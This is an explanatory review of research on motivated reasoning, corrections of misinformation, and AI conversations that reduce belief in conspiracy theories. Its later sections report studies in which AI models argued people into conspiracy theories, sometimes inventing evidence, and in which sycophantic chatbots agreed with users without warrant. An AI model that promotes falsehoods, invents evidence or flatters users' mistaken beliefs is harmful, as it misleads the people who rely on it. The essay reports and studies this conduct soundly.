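In an extreme case, a black-and-white thinker believes a claim completely if the evidence looks positive and rejects it completely if it looks negative. Suppose the evidence can range from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for), and that believing adds 0.5 to how it looks while disbelieving subtracts 0.5. If the true value is −0.3, a believer sees 0.2 and keeps believing, while a disbeliever sees −0.8 and keeps disbelieving. The believer changes his mind only when the true value falls below −0.5, and it must then rise above 0.5 before he believes again. Someone with a weaker bias, who believes claims to varying degrees, would change her mind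 gradually and never get stuck in either belief.

Other beliefs and other people can make a biased belief harder to give up. A person who thinks the world is basically just may reject dire warnings about global warming, because accepting them would mean giving up that larger view. And the more of her friends share a belief, the more it hurts her socially to abandon it. Once enough of them change their minds, the same pressure pushes her to change hers.

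This would explain why many arguments can fail before a conversation with one friend succeeds. When the evidence stands at −0.45, the believer in the example is almost ready to change his mind, but nobody could tell by asking him what he believes. The feedback also has some laboratory support. In experiments where people made a preliminary judgment about the average of a series of numbers, they gave less weight to the numbers that followed, especially those that went against it.

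Still, Scheffer and colleagues call their model "a very crude simplification" and do not measure its curves for any real belief. Distrust or strong prior beliefs could also explain why someone resists evidence for years. A sudden change of mind after that resistance would set their model apart from these explanations, but surveys that sample different people each time can't detect it. If each person changes their mind at a different point, the average changes smoothly. To see it, researchers would have to follow the same people as evidence accumulates.

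The remedy for a specific belief is sustained counterevidence, since a single correction may not reach the tipping point. Scheffer and colleagues compare this to cognitive behavioral therapy, in which patients repeatedly practice questioning a harmful belief. For rigid beliefs in general, they recommend better education and less social stress, because people under stress tend to think in black and white. They also suggest that a universal basic income might help, since similar policies tend to reduce mental health problems. That evidence doesn't show that such policies would make political beliefs less rigid.

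They also warn against treating the removal of beliefs as an engineering problem. Canadian authorities once tried to assimilate Indigenous children by sending them to residential schools. The authorities thought this was right, but people now judge it as evil.

### When stubbornness helps the group

Some philosophers think that reducing motivated reasoning would have costs. Hallsson and Kappel compare a community of biased people to a court, where each lawyer looks for the best case for one side and the result can be fairer than if both tried to be neutral. If people with different loyalties do the same in public debate, they may find arguments that impartial people would miss. (A later section discusses evidence on reasoning in groups.)

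A similar argument comes from the history of science. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria cause many stomach ulcers, other researchers ridiculed them, because the evidence at the time suggested that bacteria could not survive in stomach acid. If everyone had followed that evidence, the correct theory might have disappeared. Kevin Zollman similarly found in a formal model that a community with some stubborn members was less likely to give up on a better theory too soon.

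Loyalty to a group can also keep people from being misled by evidence that society has distorted. In the nineteenth century, medical experts agreed that long-distance running was very dangerous for women. Women were not allowed to compete, so there was little evidence to the contrary. A woman who looked for flaws in the experts' case because she disliked their conclusion about women would have been biased, but closer to the truth than an impartial reader.

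These benefits depend on the groups sharing their evidence, using reasonable methods, and giving way when the case against them becomes strong enough. Partisans who distrust each other's sources often don't share evidence. Anyone can also persuade himself that the evidence is rigged, as conspiracy theorists routinely do, so a person can't use this argument to judge whether his own stubbornness is justified.

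The ulcer example is also weaker support than it seems, because a scientist can spend years on an unlikely theory without believing it, as long as she thinks it worth testing. Societies need people to explore unpopular ideas, but it doesn't follow that they need people to misjudge how strong the evidence is. If the defense does succeed, it gives more reason to get rival groups to exchange evidence than to train people to set their loyalties aside.

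### Rational people with bad information

Neil Levy (2026) argues in *What should educators do about bad beliefs?* that most people with badly mistaken beliefs are not reasoning badly. He is concerned with beliefs that contradict a well-known expert consensus, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism. Hardly anyone can check such claims personally. People who accept climate science mostly do so because they trust scientists and those who report on them, while people who reject it trust other sources. Preferring sources who seem competent and share one's values is sensible, but it can lead to false beliefs where misleading information is common.

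Levy first argues that there is less strange belief to explain than surveys suggest. He and his colleagues asked 1,044 Australians about six existing conspiracy theories and one they had made up, in which the Canadian military was breeding an army of giant, super-intelligent raccoons. People who endorsed the raccoon theory endorsed an average of 4.08 of the other six, compared with 0.50 among everyone else. Over half of those who endorsed the raccoon theory also said both that the coronavirus was a myth and that 5G networks were spreading it. Levy concludes that many of them were joking or otherwise insincere. Some may have been careless instead, but in both cases their answers are poor evidence of what they believe.

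Sincere believers often have reasonable causes for their distrust. Distrust of official health advice is highest among groups with the worst health, and doctors have neglected some of these groups or subjected them to unethical experiments. Someone from such a group who doubts a health agency is acting much as Ann did, but with better reasons.

Levy goes too far in claiming that most evidence of irrationality disappears once researchers account for whom people already trust. In Thaler's experiment, people favored messages that suited their party even though the design ruled out any difference in prior trust. Wishes might also influence whom people trust, so a belief that follows sensibly from trusted sources could still have begun with a wish. Levy does concede that in most cases researchers cannot decisively tell motivated reasoning from rational updating.

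His remedies are mainly for institutions. Health agencies and governments should earn trust by looking after the people who distrust them, which he admits will be slow. Scientists should separate their findings from political causes where they can, so that people can accept that the climate is warming without seeming to support a party's whole platform. Teachers should present science as the work of fallible people with mixed motives who check each other's work, because students who expect perfection may lose all trust when they don't find it.

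He also recommends messengers who share the audience's values, such as evangelical pastors who accept evolution. There is evidence that partisans who speak against their own side are especially persuasive. But Levy expects audiences to become suspicious of them because of what they say, just as Ann lost faith in a source for denying something she believed.

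## Experiments in correcting false beliefs

Levy's remedies are slow because institutions have to earn people's trust first. A quicker approach is to tell people that something they believe is false. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested this by creating false beliefs in the laboratory, where they know exactly what evidence each belief is based on and can withdraw it.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

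Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, gave 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, the unfamiliar task of telling real suicide notes from fake ones, and told them that they had done well or badly. The researchers had chosen this feedback at random beforehand. They then explained this, and the students understood and accepted it, according to Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*. Even so, students told that they had done well rated their ability more highly, and expected to do better next time, than those told that they had done badly. Other students, who had watched and overheard the explanation, also kept their first impressions of the person they watched. Psychologists call this belief perseverance.

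Unlike the death penalty experiment, this one makes it easy to say how much a fair-minded person should change her mind. A student who learns that her feedback was random should return to her earlier view of herself. She might not do so if she suspected that the explanation was another lie, since the researchers had just admitted to lying. But students' false impressions of themselves generally disappeared when the researchers also described how first impressions can outlast the evidence for them. If distrust had been the problem, further explanation from the same researchers probably would not have helped.

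Anderson and colleagues found that beliefs about the world can persist too. They had 60 Stanford undergraduates read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, and see how each had answered a test of risk-taking. Half read that the successful firefighter was the bolder of the two, and half read that he was the more cautious. All wrote a page explaining the connection between risk-taking and success. Two-thirds then learned that the researchers had made it up.

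The students then predicted how successful and unsuccessful firefighters would answer some new questions. Among those who still thought the cases were real, the ones who had read about a bold success expected successful firefighters to choose the risky option more often, by 42 percentage points. The ones who had read about a cautious success expected them to choose it less often, by 11 points. Among students who knew that the cases were invented, the figures were 32 points more often and 6 points less often. So the gap between the two groups shrank from 53 points to 37, and about 70% of it survived. (Ten students who read no cases expected a difference of 19 points, so people tend to think of good firefighters as bold anyway.)

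Anderson and colleagues suggest that the beliefs persisted because of the explanations. A student who has worked out that bold firefighters rescue more people still has that reasonable thought after she learns that the two firefighters never existed. Her mistake is to forget that she would have found reasons to favor caution just as easily if she had been given the other pair of cases. The debaters in an earlier section, who came to believe the side they had to argue, may have made the same mistake. According to *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, people hold on to a discredited belief less if they explain in writing why the alternative might be true.

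### The warehouse fire

Corrections usually arrive as one more piece of news rather than from the person who invented the false claim, and another kind of experiment imitates this. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* describes one of the first, by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow. People read 13 short messages about a warehouse fire and could not turn back to earlier ones. According to the fifth message, a closet contained paint cans and gas cylinders, but according to the twelfth, it had actually been empty. After a short delay, the readers answered questions such as what might have caused the toxic fumes.

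About 30% of them still relied on the paint and gas, even though 97% of that group correctly recalled the correction. This is called the continued influence effect, in which misinformation still affects people's reasoning after they have understood a correction. In a later experiment by Johnson and Seifert, over 90% of readers mentioned the contents of the closet at least once.

A simple correction typically halves the number of references readers make to the false cause. But, as *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* points out, corrected readers often still rely on the false cause more than people who never read about it.

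One explanation is that the correction leaves readers' account of the fire without a cause for the fumes. They had attributed the fumes to burning paint, and with no other cause to replace it, they fall back on the paint. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* contrasts this with another explanation, that the false claim and its correction compete in memory. A question about fumes may remind readers of the paint cans but not of the message that retracted the claim about them. The 97% figure doesn't rule this out, because a correction is easier to recall when someone asks about it than when nothing prompts it.

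If people keep relying on a false claim because its retraction leaves a gap in their account of events, a correction should fill that gap, for example with evidence that arson caused a fire. If they rely on it because they fail to recall the correction, the correction should be closely linked to the claim, so that thinking of one brings back the other. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* treats the two explanations as complementary, and a good correction could easily do both.

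Some of these readers may also not be making a mistake. A person who knows that the closet was empty may still write "paint" when asked what might have caused the fumes, because the story offers no better answer. The results can therefore depend a good deal on how researchers ask the questions and whom they compare. In one experiment in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, 166 people answered closed questions instead of writing their own answers. Those who had read both the false claim and the correction relied on the claim no more than those who had read only the correction. With about 56 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small difference, but probably not a large one.

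A correction usually repeats the false claim, which might make the claim seem truer through the illusory truth effect. If so, a correction that leaves out the myth should work better. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* tested this idea on climate myths. In the first experiment, 588 Americans read a correction that began with the myth, began with the facts, or gave only the facts. The format made little difference.

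### Do corrections backfire?

In 2010, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that a correction in a news story made conservatives more convinced that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Journalists and other researchers often treated this "backfire effect" as a general rule. If it were one, fact-checking would tend to strengthen the false beliefs it is meant to correct.

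Other researchers have rarely been able to reproduce the backfire effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested 52 corrections in five experiments with 10,100 people, and none backfired. The Logic of Science's *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026), a science blog post, lists over a dozen publications that failed to find the effect reliably, including Guess and Coppock's death penalty experiment and some work by Nyhan and Reifler.

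In *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions*, Nyhan concludes that corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate, and that others had exaggerated how general his own finding was. The usual view now is that corrections seldom make beliefs less accurate on average, even on the topics where researchers first saw this happen. A few people may still hold a false belief more strongly after a correction, but this won't show in the average if more people accept the correction.

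### Averaging success with failure

In 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín combined 205 effect sizes from experiments on correcting false claims about science, with 60,861 participants. The average effect, d = 0.19, was not distinguishable from zero, and they concluded that attempts to debunk such claims were, on average, not successful. They later fixed some coding mistakes, which changed the average to 0.11, from 245 effect sizes, according to *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025).

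*Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025) explains that this discouraging result depends on an odd definition of success. Suppose a false claim raises belief from 20 to 60 on a 100-point scale, and a correction lowers it to 40. The correction has removed 20 of the 40 points the claim had added and left the other 20. Chan and Albarracín counted what corrections removed as positive and what they left as negative, then averaged the two. The average here is zero, even though the correction undid half of the claim's effect.

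Simmons analyzed the two kinds of result separately and found that corrections reduced false beliefs by 0.48 but left them 0.39 higher than if people had never met the misinformation. Butler and colleagues also objected to combining the two kinds of result. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the original result, but the effect became statistically significant when they used other methods of averaging.

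Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend their choice to combine measures of how much a correction reduces a false belief with measures of how much of the belief remains. They argue that debunking a claim means getting rid of it, not just weakening it. Only 28% of the experiments included both measures, so combining them let Chan and Albarracín use all the data. They also found signs that researchers who study corrections tend not to publish the ones that fail, while researchers who study lingering beliefs tend not to publish cases where little lingers. Averaging the two kinds of result partly cancels these distortions.

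That is a good reason to suspect that published corrections look more effective than they are, but not to call a half-successful correction a failure. Chan and Albarracín themselves estimate the effect of corrections at 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50), and say they never suggested corrections had no effect.

An earlier meta-analysis by Chan, Albarracín and others, which was not limited to science, found a much larger effect, between 1.14 and 1.33. One likely reason for the difference is that people often have views about vaccines or the climate before an experiment starts, but not about a fire invented for the experiment. In the 2023 data, corrections worked better when they were detailed, when people probably already knew both sides of the issue, and when the issue was not politically polarized.

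### Correcting conspiracy theories

Beliefs in conspiracy theories are harder to shift. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, by the psychologist Lukasz Stasielowicz, combines 273 effect sizes from 56 samples with 27,996 people. The average effect was g = 0.16, with a likely range of 0.12 to 0.20. If beliefs follow a bell curve, the average person who received an intervention ended up believing less in conspiracy theories than about 56% of the people who didn't, compared with 50% if the interventions had no effect.

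In Dolan (2026), *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, Stasielowicz explains that checking a conspiracy theory's particular claims, such as its dates and numbers, tended to work better than ridicule or general lessons in skepticism. Offering another explanation of the events also seemed to help, which fits the idea that a correction should replace the explanation it removes. Studies that followed several of his recommendations could reach effects above 0.3. But one of these recommendations is to measure beliefs with several questions instead of one, which helps researchers detect a change but doesn't persuade anyone.

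An earlier review points the other way. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (2023) covered 25 studies with 7,179 people. Most of the interventions it examined did not work, and those that taught critical thinking did best. Stasielowicz had more data, but both reviews mostly compare methods across different studies, which also differ in their participants, theories and questionnaires. An experiment that assigned people at random to fact-checks or critical thinking lessons would be a fairer contest. (A later section covers conversations with AI systems, which can tailor their arguments to each person.)

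Effects were also larger when researchers measured the same beliefs that the intervention had targeted. Someone who gives up a myth about vaccines will probably keep her beliefs about government surveillance. Correcting false beliefs across a whole society takes a lot of work, since each new theory needs its own rebuttal.

Even the small average effect may be an overestimate. Stasielowicz rated 82% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, largely because participants can guess what the researchers want. Someone who has just read a rebuttal of a conspiracy theory and then gets a questionnaire about that theory knows which answer would please the researchers.

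He also warns that a few interventions seemed to strengthen conspiracy beliefs. This might be a real backfire effect, but small studies will produce some such results by chance. If an intervention's true effect is 0.16 and each study's standard error is 0.2, the intervention will appear to strengthen these beliefs in about one study in five.

### Changing a belief without changing a vote

Most of these experiments measure only whether people still believe a claim. A correction might reduce belief in the claim without changing what people think of the person who made it, or how they act.

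During the 2016 American presidential campaign, Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood showed people fact-checks of Donald Trump's claims about crime and unemployment. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, including those of Trump's supporters, but did not measurably change his supporters' opinion of him. Briony Swire and colleagues likewise found that after a correction, Trump's supporters believed his false statements less but were no less willing to vote for him.

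Voters who accept a correction but still support their candidate are not necessarily putting loyalty before evidence. Suppose a man supports a candidate because he wants lower taxes and conservative judges. If he learns that the candidate was wrong about the crime rate, he has a reason to trust the candidate's statistics less, but hardly any reason to want higher taxes. He might also assume that all politicians exaggerate, in which case he learns little about this one from the fact-check.

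Attitudes can recover completely after a correction when they were based mainly on the false claim. In *Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher’s Credibility?*, people read an accusation against a scientist and then learned that the scientist had been cleared. Their opinion of the scientist rose back to about the level held by people who had read no accusation. They probably knew little else about the scientist, whereas Trump's supporters knew a great deal about Trump.

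There is much less evidence on behavior. In 2015, Nyhan and Reifler reported that correcting the myth that the flu vaccine can cause flu made people less likely to believe it. But the correction made people who were very worried about side effects less willing to get vaccinated. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues later looked for backfire effects from correcting vaccine myths and found none. The experiments on Trump and the flu vaccine measured intentions, and none recorded how people voted or whether they got vaccinated.

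Stasielowicz hopes that weakening conspiracy beliefs even slightly could improve vaccine uptake across a population. That is possible, since a small effect on millions of people can matter, but his meta-analysis measured only beliefs.

### How quickly corrections fade

Most experiments measure beliefs straight after the correction. Those that measure them later give mixed results, and the most encouraging results come from researchers who planted a false belief and then admitted it. In *Unringing the bell*, 52% of participants came to believe in an event that had never happened. Right after the researchers explained the deception, 7% still believed in it, and three days later 8% did. *Debriefing works* followed people for a week after a study that had shown them fake news stories. At the end of the week, they found the stories the researchers had debunked less believable than fake stories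 they had never seen. Some still seemed to remember the events in the debunked stories, but most of these people knew the events weren't real.

A fact-checker has less authority than someone who admits to having made the story up, and ordinary corrections seem to wear off sooner, though how much sooner is unclear. In 2020, Porter and Wood tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and could still detect most of the effects more than two weeks later. But when John Carey and colleagues tested fact-checks about Covid-19 in the United States, Britain and Canada, the improvement in people's beliefs had disappeared by later rounds of the survey, even among people who had seen fact-checks repeatedly. *The Effect of Correcting Neuromyths on Students’ and Teachers’ Later Reasoning* cites earlier research on myths about learning, in which a correction could stop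 affecting beliefs within a month. People's intentions to put the myths into practice could also return to their original level.

Nyhan gives two reasons why misperceptions survive for years after fact-checkers have debunked them. People forget the corrections, and politicians and the media may go on repeating the false claims after the fact-checkers have moved on.

People who still believe a debunked rumor may have resisted the correction, or it may have lowered their belief only for a while. Suppose two women each give a rumor a 70% chance of being true a month after reading a correction. One never changed her mind. The other dropped to 50% on the day she read it and then drifted back. A poll taken that month would record the same answer from both. To tell them apart, a study would have to question them before the correction, just after it and again later.

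The experiments suggest that the second woman is more typical. People usually accept part of a correction, even an unwelcome one, and then partly or fully return to their old belief. Repeating the correction is unlikely to help the woman who never changed her mind, but hearing it from someone she trusts might. The woman who drifted back to her old belief had found the correction fairly convincing, but she may need to hear it about as often as she hears the rumor.

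## Conversations with AI systems as a way of changing beliefs

A fact-check gives every reader the same argument, but people can believe the same rumor for different reasons. One man may think the American government planned the September 11 attacks because of how the towers fell, and another because of who profited from the wars that followed. A rebuttal about the strength of steel doesn't address the second man's reason. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that this is why corrections of conspiracy theories often fail. They used a large language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to respond to each believer's own reasons.

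### How the experiments worked

Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. The model condensed this into one statement, and they rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which had been given their reasons and rating and instructed to talk them out of the theory. The conversation took about eight minutes, and afterwards they rated the same statement again. A randomly chosen control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic instead, which shows how much ratings change when nobody argues against the theory.

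In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group. About 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. In a second, larger experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. The researchers questioned people from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and their belief had not risen again, whereas the effects of ordinary corrections often fade within weeks.

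Those are the figures as first published. *Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan's summary, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, reports that the researchers had applied their exclusion rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Their September 2026 correction, in *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, covers 2,044 people instead of 2,190 and still shows a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. Brendan Nyhan, whose work on the backfire effect appears in the previous section, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

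### Whether facts or manner do the persuading

The model was polite, patient and fluent as well as well informed, and any of these might have changed people's minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, altered one feature of the conversation at a time in an experiment with 1,290 believers. The main versions had these results:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
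|---|---|
| Original procedure | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly less effective. The model still described the theory as false, but it used stories and expressed sympathy for the people affected, such as the victims of September 11. That instruction removed specific facts, sources and reasoning together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. With about 130 people in most groups, it could also have missed any difference smaller than six or seven points. The way the model presents its case may therefore matter somewhat, though probably less than the content.

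The table also helps address the doubt, which applies to all studies of this kind, that people may just give the answer the researchers seem to want. In every version, participants read replies from the model calling the theory false, so the pressure to agree should have been similar. Yet belief fell by less than four points when the replies contained no facts. Telling people the model's purpose didn't increase the effect either. A wish to please the researchers could account for some of the change, but probably not most of it.

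A second experiment in the same paper used a newer model, GPT-5.2, with 903 people. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation and by 1.4 in the control group. Some participants got just one message, tailored to their reasons, and could not reply. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, and the researchers estimate that the single message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

The standardised effect sizes from these experiments, 1.15 and 0.79 in 2024, are much larger than the average of 0.16 for other ways of countering conspiracy theories. Part of the gap comes from the calculation. The experiments included only people whose first ratings were in the upper half of the scale, so those ratings were close together, and dividing by a small spread gives a large effect. In the first *Just the Facts* experiment, the fall of 10.9 points is 0.70 standard deviations using the spread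 of ratings before the conversation, but 0.44 using the spread afterwards. The smaller figure is still well above 0.16, though less exceptional.

### Other topics and other messengers

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested AI conversations on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. The conversations reduced their confidence more than telling them the claim was wrong, and it made no significant difference whether the model tailored its case to their information or to their values. Confidence fell most among the firmest believers, though theirs also had the furthest to fall. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that such conversations also work on emerging conspiracy theories.

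Beliefs that don't involve a conspiracy seem harder to shift. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) also included participants who held other beliefs that experts reject, such as pseudoscientific claims. These participants' confidence in their beliefs fell by about 5 points, compared with 10 for those who believed conspiracy theories.

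That experiment mainly tested whether people yield to the model because they think a machine is impartial. The researchers told some of the 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert, and found no difference between the two groups. The comparison is a little unclear because only 45% of the second group wrote something afterwards that clearly showed they thought the expert was human.

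In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in Covid-19 conspiracy theories less when people knew they were talking to an AI. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points among these people and by 13.8 among those who thought they were talking to a person. The researchers had expected the AI label to help. Participants also considered the supposed person more neutral. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that the person was real, and if these were the more suspicious participants, excluding them makes the human label look more effective than it was. But they had started with about the same level of belief as the rest. Ballot and colleagues suggest that the public may have grown warier of AI since the earlier experiment, especially on health.

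On either result, the AI's reputation isn't what persuades people. A well-informed human could presumably be just as persuasive, but hardly anyone knows enough about steel, ballistics, virology and vote counting to answer whatever a stranger brings up.

### What this means for motivated belief

These experiments count strongly against the view, which many psychologists had held, that facts are nearly useless against conspiracy theories because believers want or need the theories to be true. In *Just the Facts*, belief still fell 9.8 points more than in the control group among people who called their theory very or extremely important to their understanding of the world. Among the other participants it fell 14.7 points more than in the control group, but the difference between 9.8 and 14.7 could be due to chance. Belief also fell about 7 points more than in the control group among people who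 said that most of those close to them agreed with the theory.

Wishes may still play a part. In the simple model of valued beliefs from an earlier section, better evidence changes minds but leaves the bias in place. We would therefore expect a fall from 80 to 66 both from someone with a strong wish who has learned something new and from someone with no wish who had only ever heard one side. To tell them apart, we would need to know how far the AI's arguments should have moved them. The experiments do rule out the stronger claim that motive makes people unresponsive to evidence.

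The average may also hide how the people who matter most respond. Even with GPT-5.2, about three-quarters of those who began above the midpoint stayed at or above it. A study republished by Brewminate found that people softened their beliefs when asked to reflect on them, with or without a chatbot. Its researchers warn that the believers who pose the greatest social problems may be immune.

### Arguing for what is false

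An AI system that can argue people out of a false belief might also argue them into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Ordinary GPT-4o changed beliefs nearly as much in both directions, and complied with almost every request to promote the theory.

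The truth had some advantages over falsehood. Among people who talked to the stripped-down model, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. People also became much less willing to post in support of a theory after hearing the case against it, but only slightly more willing after hearing the case for it, although these were mock posts that nobody published. When a second conversation rebutted the false claims, belief dropped below where it had started. However, the correction came immediately and included an admission that the first conversation had been misleading, and a real propagandist would not admit this.

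Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points and left its ability to debunk almost unchanged. The rise shrank partly because GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory at all in about 15% of these conversations. The remaining rise shows that true statements can mislead too. For example, a model arguing that aircraft secretly spray the population could truthfully say that governments seed clouds from the air, and leave the reader to draw the wrong conclusion.

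The researchers then compared four newer models, which kept their normal safeguards but were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. The ranking is probably out of date because the companies have since released newer models, but GPT-5.2's result shows that a company can build a capable model that mostly refuses such instructions.

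An AI system can become more persuasive and less accurate even when nobody asks it to lie. In the 2024 experiments, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the claims examined as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, but those models were arguing for true positions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on British political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Models persuaded best when told to supply plenty of facts and evidence, yet the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A reader in the middle of a conversation can't check a dozen claims, so a false one may persuade as well as a true one.

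### Chatbots that agree with the user

In the experiments so far, researchers told the model what to argue. In ordinary use, a chatbot is more likely to go along with the user. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) defines sycophancy in AI systems, in the usual broad sense, as agreeing with users even when agreement isn't warranted.

An AI system that agrees with everything a user says gives him no evidence that he is right. But if he takes each agreement as slight support for his theory, he will grow more certain with every reply.

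*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which 557 people worked on a version of Wason's number puzzle while a chatbot responded to their guesses about the rule. An ordinary chatbot hindered discovery of the rule and raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to agree with them. Steve Rathje and colleagues had reported in 2025 that sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. In two experiments with 1,604 people, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that chatbots that took the user's side in a personal conflict made people less inclined to repair it.

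Unlike propaganda, this danger can arise without anyone intending it. A believer who wants reassurance can get it from the same kind of system that would have changed his mind if instructed to.

### Ordinary use, and the prospects for a whole population

Everyday AI products have had mixed results in recent tests of how they handle false claims. The broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked popular chatbots about falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) also found fault with those summaries. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several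 models when it asked about false claims circulating online, in some cases even after it had published its own fact-check. None of these tests measured what users went on to believe.

The wording of a question also matters. In the experiments, people had to state a belief and then face the case against it. Users at home can ask which chemicals planes are spraying without ever asking whether they spray any. They can also choose a different chatbot. Euronews' *Uncensored AI* (2026) describes one, marketed as uncensored, that spreads conspiracy theories about Europe.

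People can change their beliefs in response to a challenge they didn't seek out. Participants in *Just the Facts* signed up for a paid online study without knowing that it concerned conspiracy theories, and in the second experiment only 5% of those assigned to the full conversation dropped out. Counting the dropouts' beliefs as unchanged hardly reduced the effect. But the participants were already willing to take surveys for money. The researchers' public website, DebunkBot, depends on people choosing to visit it, and *Debunkbot Analysis* (2025) mentions Costello's suggestion that a version called "EagleChat" might appeal to a different audience.

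Reach is therefore the main limit. In the Covid experiment, it took about nine conversations with a labeled AI to bring one more person below the midpoint. That would be expensive with trained canvassers and is cheap with software. But if a conversation lowers belief by 13 points and only 5% of believers ever have one, the average among all believers falls by about two-thirds of a point. A single tailored message could reach more people, for instance in a reply on social media, though someone would first have to find out what each person's reasons were. (A later section covers notes written by AI systems on social platforms.)

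Wide use would also make the AI systems themselves a political issue. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was worse at correcting economic misconceptions when people thought it was politically biased. A party that disliked the corrections could make them less persuasive by accusing the company behind the model of bias, whether or not the accusation was fair.

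That company, or whoever else writes the model's instructions, also decides what it argues for. The method's low cost makes it just as attractive to a propagandist as to a health agency, and users might not notice when the model is misleading them. In the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, participants rated GPT-4o's arguments as stronger and more informative when it was misleading them than when it was telling them the truth.

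## Trials of training individuals to reason with less bias

Training in reasoning targets the habits behind belief in conspiracy theories, so one course could in principle help with many such beliefs. By contrast, an AI system that argues someone out of one conspiracy theory does little to prepare him for the next. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomized trials of such training, with 10,941 students. Across the 41 trials in its meta-analysis, the average effect was g = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student reasons with less bias than about 60% of untrained students.

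The true effect may be smaller. Swaryandini and colleagues judged that every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning that weaknesses in how researchers ran or reported it could have distorted the result. They also found some risk of publication bias, which arises when trials with disappointing results go unpublished. The improvement was on the tasks that the training targeted, and it is still unclear whether students went on to make better decisions outside the classroom.

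### Why confirmation bias is hard to shift

Training reduced some biases much more than others. Overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback. Representativeness, the habit of judging how likely something is by how typical it looks, seemed hard to overcome. Confirmation bias was "almost impossible to budge", according to *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a blog post by two of the researchers. Students could understand the bias and still look for information that supported what they already believed.

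The researchers don't claim to know why, but feedback is probably part of the reason. In the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), Swaryandini says that people stay overconfident because nobody tells them when they are wrong. A teacher can easily give them that feedback. A student who is 90% sure of each of 20 answers and gets 13 right can see that she was too confident. Confirmation bias is harder to expose. Someone who reads only articles that agree with her never finds out what the others would have told her, and everything she does read suggests she was right.

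Overconfidence is also easier to reduce than confirmation bias, since people can score better by lowering all their confidence estimates. No single adjustment like this corrects confirmation bias, because the term covers several habits, including which evidence people look for and how much they trust it.

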